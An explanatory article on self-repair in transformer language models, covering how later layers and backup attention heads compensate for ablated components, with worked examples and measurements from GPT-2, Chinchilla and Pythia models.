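# Self-repair in language models: how later layers compensate for changes to earlier activations

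## Residual stream, interventions and kinds of effect

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model's later layers to offset changes to its earlier ones. Researchers first described it in 2022, in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. One of the field's main methods is to delete part of a network and observe how the output changes. Self-repair makes this method unreliable, because deleting an important part can have little visible effect. It also matters for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, because later layers may shrink that vector.

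The usual example comes from GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. After "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", it predicts "Mary". The model gives every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the gap between two logits determines how much likelier one token is than the other. In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability software library TransformerLens, the gap between the right and the wrong name averages 3.55 over eight prompts of this kind, so the right name is about 35 times as likely. One small component, attention head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), directly contributes 2.99 of that gap. Deleting this head at the last token should therefore reduce the gap to 0.57, but the gap only falls to 2.92.

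Other heads had changed. L10H7, which normally pushes against the right name, pushed less hard, which added about 1. L10H10 pushed harder in favour of the name, which added about 0.8. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had already found that removing all the heads that normally copy the name to the output shrank the gap by only 5%.

### The model as a running sum

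A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most language models since, turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). In each layer, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) add to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing transformers. Each attention head computes which earlier positions to copy information from and what to copy. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's current activation.

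Write z(l) for the stream after layer l, a(l) for the summed output of that layer's heads and m(l) for the output of its MLP. The stream starts as z(0), the embedding of the token and its position, and then

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = U · Norm(z(L)), where Norm(z) = g × z / σ(z)

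Here g is a learned weight for each entry of the vector, and σ(z) is the root mean square of the entries. The model studied in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, called RMSNorm. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset.

σ depends on the whole stream, but researchers usually freeze it at its value from the unmodified run. Each logit is then a sum with one term for the embedding, one for every head and one for every neuron. This shortcut hides the change that an ablation makes to σ. With σ frozen, a component with output c contributes u · c / σ to a token's logit, where u is that token's row of U with g folded in. This contribution is the component's direct effect. The 2.99 for L9H9 is its direct effect on the difference between the two names' logits.

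The logit lens does the same calculation at an intermediate layer, applying the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream there and skipping the later layers. On the Mary-and-John prompts, the lens shows no preference for the correct name until layer 7. The preference then rises sharply at the attention heads of layer 9 and declines afterward.

Heads and neurons are built into the architecture, but each one need not correspond to a single concept. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its direction may represent one concept the model uses.

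### Taking a signal out

Ablation means overwriting a component's output while the model runs. The simplest replacement is zero, which the TransformerLens demonstration uses. But zero is not neutral for a component whose average output is not zero. Wang and colleagues pointed out that later components may rely on that average as if it were a built-in constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

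Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of texts. This removes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what they share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so the choice of texts determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

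Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different text. The replacement is a value the component actually produces, but a single sample can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues drew their replacements from 15 alternative prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

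The choice of ablation method can change the result. According to the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, Li and Janson found in 2024 that three common methods disagreed by a factor of 3 to 10 on the Mary-and-John task. In the post's own example, zero ablation showed a clear link between one head and one sparse autoencoder latent, but mean ablation did not. This matters for self-repair because a crude ablation both removes a signal and puts the residual stream into an unusual state, and a later layer could be responding to either.

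Activation patching gives finer control. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".

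Both prompts are in English and call for a place, so the patch changes only the landmark. Resample ablation patches in this direction, from a different prompt into the one under study, and tests whether an activation is necessary for the answer. Patching the other way, from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't, tests whether the activation is sufficient. The two tests give different results when either of two components could produce the answer alone, which is roughly the case for a head with a backup. Removing just one of them leaves the answer intact, so neither appears necessary, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

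### Putting a signal in

Steering leaves the components alone and adds a vector to the stream:

h → h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Researchers commonly compute v by subtracting activations on one kind of text from activations on another. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes a 2023 version that uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and a later version that averages over many pairs. v can also be the direction of a sparse autoencoder latent.

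In a typical set-up, from *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), v is the mean activation on one class of test items minus the mean on the rest, scaled to length one. The experimenters add αv at layer 40, at every token position. The model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α. They chose layer 40 partly because half the network comes after it, so the vector can influence more of the computation. This also leaves more layers that can counteract the vector. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector varies with the hidden state it is added to and the computation that follows.

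Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from removing signals, and people often use it to argue about steering, which adds them. Formally, both operations add a vector to the residual stream, since replacing an output c with c′ shifts the stream by c′ − c. The same steering vector v can also be used for removal. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents activation addition alongside directional ablation, which removes the stream's component along v.

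Zero ablation removes only what a component wrote on a given prompt, so the size of the change depends on the prompt. With a steering vector, the experimenter chooses the size and can add the vector where no component would have written anything like it, at a strength that never occurred in training. A later layer that compensates for a missing signal will not necessarily counteract an excess one.

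Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablation and steering on one scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, and set a neuron that carries the verdict to different strengths, or doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value and −1 is its value on the partner statement. At 0, halfway between, the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false. Zero, mean and resample ablation all correspond to doses on this scale, which vary with the prompt. Doses beyond −1 inject more contrast than the pair contains, as strong steering does. In four instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, the contributions of most of the later units they tested changed almost linearly with dose between +1 and −1, then levelled off past −1. Ablation findings about later layers may therefore carry over to weak steering, but much less safely to strong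 steering. Even applying them to weak steering is an extrapolation, because Ahmad and colleagues changed neurons the model already used for the task, while a steering vector can point in any direction.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Deleting L9H9 gave two different numbers for the head's importance, a direct effect of 2.99 and an actual fall in the gap of 0.63. Both are correct, and a two-layer model is enough to explain why.

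In a toy model without normalization, the embedding adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, component A in the first layer adds a = 3, and component B in the second layer adds an amount that may depend on a. The intervention sets a to zero. The direct effect is the change in the logit when B keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when B recomputes its output from the altered stream. The indirect effect is the change when A keeps its normal output but B takes the output it would have had after the intervention. The table gives three rules for B.

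| What B adds | Logit, intact | A removed, B frozen | A removed, B recomputed | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5a − 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 2 − 0.5a | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

All three models give the same logit before any intervention, and A has the same direct effect in each. In the second, B builds on A's output, so removing A does extra damage. In the third, B's output rises when A is removed and makes up for half the loss. McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model behaved more like the third, with the direct effect larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected the second pattern, as one naively would, since later layers presumably use what earlier ones supply.

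The three effects add up exactly here because the toy model is linear. In a real model they add up only approximately, but separating them is still useful. For L9H9, the direct effect of deletion is −2.99 and the total effect is 2.92 − 3.55 = −0.63. Later changes therefore recovered about 2.36, nearly four fifths of the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this recovered portion as self-repair. L10H7 and L10H10 account for about 1.8 of it. The final normalization scaled everything up by 4% on average, too little to explain the rest. These figures come from eight prompts and a zero ablation, so they are more an illustration than a measurement.

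A later component can make an ablation's total effect small by cancelling the earlier component's output or by replacing it when it is missing, and the total effect alone does not distinguish the two. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with the model y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is a later component's response. The ablation sets x to zero. If f is always −x, it cancels x, and y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is ablated, it replaces x, and y is always u. The total effect is exactly zero in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to check f before the ablation, when it is −u in the first case and 0 in the second.

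## What self-repair is and how it is measured

McGrath and colleagues set out to automate ablation studies. A program that maps a network by deleting its parts relies on the assumption that deleting the most important parts does the most damage. This assumption often failed in their model, so they investigated why.

### The Hydra effect

The model was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind. The prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each gave a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", for the model to complete, in this case with "baseball". On 1,209 of these prompts, McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't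 change the probabilities.

"The Hydra Effect" compared each layer's direct effect with the total effect of a resample ablation at the last token, averaged over 15 replacements. The total effect was usually smaller, although the researchers had expected it to be larger because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. The two measures also correlated poorly outside the late layers.

To find which layers compensated for an ablation, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after it. In one example they ablated attention layer 18. Its own contribution fell to about zero on average, though it varied a lot between individual replacement activations. Most later attention layers hardly changed, but the contribution of layer 20 rose substantially. Several later MLPs, which had been lowering the top token's logit, now lowered it less. They named the rise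 in a later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They admit that the name fits loosely, since sometimes only one later attention layer compensates, and it doesn't make up for the whole loss.

A few examples prove little, so they repeated the procedure for every layer and all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation they added up the downstream changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

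The ablated layer's direct effect predicted this sum well for middle layers, but not for early or very late ones. At attention layer 23, it accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. Early layers have almost no direct effect, however much damage their removal does, and very late layers have few layers after them to compensate. Compensation was incomplete past layer 13. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost direct effect.

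Attention layers supplied much of the response to early ablations, and MLPs supplied more of it as the ablation moved deeper. For the ablation at layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLPs that had stopped suppressing the answer. Layer 23, which had the tightest fit, therefore shows hardly any Hydra effect in the narrow sense of another attention layer compensating. "Self-repair" is a better name for the total response because it covers compensation by any component.

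### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues had suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small may result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so may favor redundant components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random, so dropout is not a necessary cause.

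Dropout could still increase self-repair where developers use it. The cleanest test would compare models that differ only in how much dropout they were trained with. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes suitable models, versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but it compares their performance and how easily they can be edited, not their self-repair. The question is mostly historical for large current models, whose developers usually omit dropout because a single pass over the training data causes little overfitting.

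It is unclear why self-repair exists. Nobody ablates a model in ordinary use, so robustness to ablation seems like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without direct evidence, that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks components during training, which, like dropout, would favor networks that have replacements. Training does seem able to change the amount of self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of head L9H9 grew steadily during fine-tuning on the Mary-and-John task, until an abrupt shift. That result is consistent with several explanations, including that self-repair is a by-product of something else the model learns.

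### A formula for single heads

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to individual attention heads and from factual prompts to general text. Their definition is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token. Replacing its output with one from unrelated text brings this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

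The formula measures the net effect of everything that happens after the head, including changes in the final normalization, so helpful and harmful changes can cancel.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for every attention head in Pythia-1B, an open model built for research, using 1 million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. For many heads, removing the head changed the final logit less than its direct effect implied. Some of these heads were in the last layer. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads and can have made up the difference.

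Most heads contribute substantially on only a small share of tokens, so an average over a million tokens mostly reflects tokens where a head contributes little. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, many later-layer heads showed self-repair in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Self-repair therefore also occurs outside factual recall, and when a single head is ablated rather than a whole layer.

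Rushing and Nanda call the effect imperfect because, averaged over general text, removing a head still leaves a noticeable loss. They also call it noisy, and it varies greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, they plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, showed clear self-repair on average, but on single tokens the later changes could recover almost nothing or more than the whole loss. When they recovered more than the whole loss, removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For another head, L20H14, the direct effects were often large, but the change in the logit had no clear relation to them. Rushing and Nanda suspect nearly complete repair there. They had hoped that the poor correlations in the earlier work came from ablating whole layers, but ablating single heads did not give cleaner results.

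The noise also makes percentages hard to trust. When a head contributes almost nothing on a token, dividing the amount repaired by the head's direct effect gives an enormous value, and a few of these can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda had to clip these ratios to between 0 and 100% to get usable figures, so any claim that a mechanism repairs some percentage of a head's effect depends partly on choices like this.

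### Measurements in newer and larger models

The most detailed recent measurement is from November 2026. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the Mary-and-John task and removed the heads that find the right name and raise its logit. They split the result exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that was removed, and H is how far the logit gap between the two names fell. R is the part recovered because certain heads that normally push against the predicted name pushed less. B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. The total repair, D − H, is the same quantity as in Rushing and Nanda's formula, applied to a logit gap.

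In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which B supplied 0.51 and R 0.32. Llama 3.1 8B also showed repair, but the amount varied greatly with model size. The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts for six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, Gupta and colleagues chose an ablation that removed about 0.8 logits.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the gap | Share repaired |
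|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the gap widened. The three smallest models favoured the right name slightly more after losing heads that supported it. The three largest recovered less than half of the loss.

The Pythia series shows that the amount of self-repair on one task can change severalfold within one model family, but this is not enough to conclude that self-repair fades as models grow. The Chinchilla model is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, and its middle layers recovered about 70%. The two experiments differ in task, in the kind of ablation and in what was ablated, and any of these could explain the difference in repair.

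Ahmad and colleagues also found some kind of compensation in four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, but they interpret it as opposition that was there all along. They also criticize the usual practice of measuring compensation by direct effects, because a direct effect is a less reliable guide to what a component does the further the component is from the output. Studies that look for changes in direct effects will therefore tend to find compensation in the last layers, whether or not it is concentrated there.

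### Redundancy, breakage and pruning

Self-repair requires some other part of the computation to change in response to a component's removal, so a small total effect doesn't always mean self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the right answer's logit, which is 3 higher than its nearest rival's. Removing one head lowers the logit by 2, and the model still gives the right answer because the heads are redundant. Nothing else has changed, so Δlogit equals ΔDE and self-repair is zero.

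Real components often show both redundancy and self-repair. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 Small, and the gap between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Their combined contribution rose from 0.57 before the removal to 1.68 after it. The original 0.57 is redundancy, and only the increase of 1.11 is self-repair.

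Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This suggests compensation, but effects can fail to add up for other reasons. *Accordion* (2026) reports that, in a model that runs some of its layers twice, removing several of these repetitions at once has a different effect from the sum of the single removals, and notes that this does not by itself identify compensation. A better test is to freeze the backups. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run, and the gap fell by a further 0.57. If the backups were merely redundant, freezing them would have made no difference.

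A harder case arises inside a single attention head. A head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for earlier positions into weights that sum to 1, then outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1. Knocking out the first score moves its weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. The information was redundant, but the head also shifted its weights in response to the intervention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. They found instances in every input they examined, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input across models and datasets, although these counts depend on their thresholds. Rushing and Nanda's formula would not detect self-repair in such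 a head, because the head's output and direct effect stay the same.

Models can also show redundancy without any intervention. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), an algorithm that searches for the components behind a behaviour can return different but interchangeable sets for different batches of inputs. These sets are alternative descriptions of how the intact model works, whereas the Hydra effect is a change that follows an ablation.

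Downstream breakage is the opposite of self-repair: later components that relied on the removed head do worse without it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by 0.8, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda set such cases aside. But breakage and repair can happen in the same run, and the formula then gives only the difference between them.

In Pythia-2.8B, for example, Gupta and colleagues removed 0.89 logits of direct contribution and the gap fell by 0.48, so net repair was 0.41. When they repeated the ablation while holding the main compensating heads at their normal outputs, the gap fell by 1.77, about twice what they had removed. The compensating heads had been preventing roughly 1.29 logits of damage, and other changes had been causing 0.88 logits of additional damage. This split is approximate because freezing heads also disturbs the components after them. Still,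 the net repair of 0.41 can't distinguish this case from one in which little else had changed.

Pruning deletes weights or whole heads so that a model needs fewer resources to run. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain why models often still perform well afterward. But a pruned model can also perform well because the deleted parts contributed nothing, which leaves nothing to repair. Gupta and colleagues found that average repair varied around zero when they deleted half of the eligible heads at random. When they chose deletions that included the important name-finding heads, repair was positive in every Pythia model, though smaller in the larger ones.

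Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, is a more awkward case because the heads keep working. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the gap between the names fell by only 0.54. Anyone looking at the output alone would have thought the heads were largely intact. With more careful rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in the 12-billion-parameter model. A compression method may therefore look harmless on a small model largely because of repair that won't occur in a larger one.

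### Ablation as a measure of importance

Ablating components one at a time underestimates the importance of the main head, because a backup compensates for its loss, and of the backup, because it isn't needed until the main head is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that this method can miss a backup entirely. They construct a model in which a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score calculated from those quantities can distinguish them. Removing the main component first makes them distinguishable.

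Gradients, a cheaper substitute for ablation, run into the same difficulty. For an attention score a_j, Edin and colleagues derive

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k), summed over all other positions k

where z is the output logit, s_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is how fast the logit rises with that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, their g values are equal and the differences are zero. The gradient then almost vanishes, even though blocking all of those positions together would change the answer. Edin and colleagues adjust the gradient to approximate such a joint removal. In their tests on input tokens, however, most of the improvement came from two other corrections, one of which holds the normalization fixed.

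Rushing and Nanda think that searching for circuits, the small sets of components behind a particular behaviour, can still work despite self-repair. The search only needs to identify which components belong to the circuit, and importance is heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering a great deal and most hardly at all. If self-repair hides half or even two thirds of a large effect, the remainder still stands out. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated ablation retains some signal as long as compensation stays below 100%.

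This is a good answer for averages over general text, where repair is partial, but a weaker one for the narrow tasks that circuit searches usually study. Rushing and Nanda concede that repair can be complete or excessive on such tasks, and that uneven repair may cause borderline components to be misclassified. The later measurements support this. On the Mary-and-John task, removing the three main heads reduced GPT-2 Small's gap by about a tenth, and comparable removals in the three smallest Pythia models did not reduce the gap on average. Someone relying on the total effect of these ablations would have concluded that the heads were nearly irrelevant, or in Pythia-1B that they were harmful.

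Even a correct measurement has to be interpreted. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or whether the components that would produce it after an ablation are. The direct effect gives more weight to the layer, and the total effect mixes the two, so neither is simply the component's true importance.

Rushing and Nanda also worry that some of what looks like repair may be an accident of the unusual internal states ablation creates. They had assumed that models contained mechanisms whose function was repair, but changed their minds when they found that the normalization step did part of it through arithmetic alone. For this reason, they advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalization fixed.

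Self-repair seems to depend on which components are removed, not only on how much their removal disturbs the model. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main name-copying heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. After removing each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when the name-copying heads were removed, but only about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the matched sets were removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model that is only partly a transformer likewise depended on what the removed block had computed, and that a disturbance of equal size did not reproduce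 it.

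## Backup heads that take over a removed head's task

Wang and colleagues identified the name-copying heads and their backups in a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small. They also traced what the removed heads do and which earlier heads those heads depend on, which makes this a good case for studying how a backup works.

### The name-copying circuit

The task is indirect object identification. Given a sentence that opens with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", not the subject, "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit gap of 3.56. The task can be solved in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced these steps to a circuit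 of 26 attention heads.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads send a similar signal by a longer route. They rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and write it into the residual stream, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
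3. Name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the right name.

The S-inhibition heads write two kinds of information, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

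gap = 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T works the same way for identity, and is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. With both inverted, the gap was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers, and speculate that they hedge the prediction so that the model's loss is lower when it is wrong.

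### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. When the gap fell by only 5%, they looked again at which heads wrote directly to the output. The negative name movers now opposed the right name less, and L10H7 even supported it. Several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues took the eight strongest that belonged to no other class, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

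The eight backup heads behave in different ways. L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 act much like name movers. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to the subject, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

L9H0 and L9H7 cannot have responded to the ablation. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, and no name mover comes before layer 9, so these two heads write the same output with or without the name movers. At most, the ablation changed how the final normalization scaled that output. The label "backup" therefore covers some heads that respond to the ablation and some that were already contributing.

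Gong and colleagues add up the direct contributions of all 144 heads. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 logits. The eight backups gained 1.11, and the other 133 heads together gained 1.17, going from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups supplied just under half of the heads' recovery. The 133 include the negative name movers. Copy suppression may explain their part in the gain, because a head that lowers the score of a name already being predicted has less to lower once the name movers are gone.

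### How a backup could respond

A backup head's only input is the residual stream, so the stream must differ in some way when the name movers are missing. Rushing and Nanda propose that an earlier component writes a signal that a task needs doing. In their account, the first capable head does the task and also writes a signal that it is done. If that head is missing, a later head reads only the signal that the task needs doing.

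Since the residual stream is a running sum, a head can add something that cancels or overrides the request, but it cannot delete it. Suppose the request has strength 1. Head A adds 2.5 to the correct name's logit and lowers the request's strength by 0.8. Head B, in a later layer, adds 2.5 times the remaining strength to the same logit.

| | A intact | A at half strength | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
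| A adds to the logit | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Request left for B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B adds to the logit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

Removing A takes away a direct effect of 2.5, but the logit falls by only 0.5, so self-repair is 2. B applies the same rule in every column, so it needs no separate mechanism for when A is removed.

In this model B's contribution rises steadily as A weakens, and the real backups behave similarly. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much extra damage removing a backup did at each step. The average damage rose almost evenly, from 0.047 logits with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them gone. The damage from removing randomly chosen heads did not rise this way. The backups are also partly active in the intact model, where L10H6 gives 29% of its attention to the right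 name and adds 0.07 to the gap. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are gone.

This kind of steady response requires only that B's output falls as A's rises, not a "task done" signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore interpret heads in this circuit as counterweights that were already offsetting the name movers before the name movers were removed.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

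Rushing and Nanda's proposal is part of a broader view of transformers, the iterative inference hypothesis. Applied to self-repair, it has five premises:

1. At every layer, the residual stream already contains a guess at the next token.
2. Many components work directly on this guess, reducing its error, instead of preparing inputs for particular later components.
3. Components in different layers can do the same task.
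4. The stream carries information about which tasks still need doing, and a component that does one changes that information.
5. Removing the component leaves the information unchanged, so a later component that can do the task does it.

The logit lens supports the first premise, since it can often extract a sensible prediction from intermediate layers. The second and third premises are enough to explain redundancy, but explaining self-repair also requires the fourth. Without it, the later head would do the same thing whether or not the earlier head had acted.

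Rushing and Nanda offer three pieces of evidence, which they call preliminary. First, the backup heads also copy names when the model runs on more general text. They can evidently do the task on their own, without an ablation, as the third premise requires.

The researchers also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, in effect deleting everything written between the two groups. The backup heads then started copying names, so the earlier stream contains what they need, and something written in between normally stops them from copying. This experiment doesn't show that the name movers wrote it, but the original ablation is partial evidence that they did, since removing only the name movers is enough to change the backup heads' behavior.

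The third result is the most relevant to the fourth premise. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads, so the head ran as if it had already written its output there. In GPT-2 Medium, adding three times the output of L21H1 reduced that head's direct effect, and the reduction grew with the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing. Head A in the example above would also be self-repressing, because its output lowers the request it responds to.

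Normalization might also explain the self-repression. Each layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else the head reads. But shrinkage alone would not obviously produce the self-reinforcing heads that Rushing and Nanda also found, whose direct effect grew under the same treatment. The "task done" hypothesis doesn't predict these either, at least not for heads that mark their task as finished. Self-repression in one head of one model also doesn't establish that name movers in another model use the same mechanism. Rushing and Nanda infer the "task done" signal from how heads behave, without locating the direction that carries it.

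They also list evidence against the hypothesis. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though this observation is anecdotal. The S-inhibition heads are part of a complex circuit that would be hard to duplicate across layers. Gong and colleagues' figures also count against the hypothesis. Removing the S-inhibition heads reduced a logit gap of about 2.57 by 1.31, and removing the induction heads reduced it by 1.34, compared with 0.28 for the name movers. Some repair could still have occurred, because nobody knows how large the reductions would have been without it. The S-inhibition and induction heads act mainly through later heads, so their direct effects don't provide a baseline.

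*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a whole circuit has a backup. The researchers found the connections that models use to represent whether something is animate, removed them, and ran the same search on what remained. They found no strong, compact backup circuit, but they note that a backup could still be spread over many more connections, or show up only with different data or a different objective.

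The hypothesis therefore fits heads that write an answer near the end of the model better than heads that prepare information for others. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic to share out, because the model always needs them, and that others may require too many resources to duplicate. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, see a tension between iterative inference and the circuit hypothesis, which holds that particular components have specialized roles. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats the two as compatible. The name-copying circuit supports the second view, because specialized heads identify the name to avoid and several more or less interchangeable heads write the answer.

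### Finding hidden backups

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out its backups. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Someone who finds only one can explain the output but can't predict what happens when that circuit fails. Wang and colleagues therefore required a circuit to match the model after ablations too, a criterion they call completeness. Their own 26-head circuit, which includes the eight backup heads, passed most of these tests. However, a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the circuit doesn't account for everything the model can fall back on.

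*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the imagined case as an OR gate, a component that responds if either of two inputs is present. Searches based on removal miss such a gate or keep only one of its inputs, chosen arbitrarily. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing either one breaks it. But restoring only one input to a corrupted run has no effect, so searches based on restoration can miss the gate.

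Their remedy is to search both by removing connections and by restoring them, then compare the results. They class a connection that only restoration finds as part of an OR gate and one that only removal finds as part of an AND gate. They treat connections that both searches find as additive. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different ones. This fits the third premise, that several heads can do one task. But the inputs to an OR gate may be merely redundant, with neither changing when the other is removed. The classification also depends on the two searches returning circuits of about equal size.

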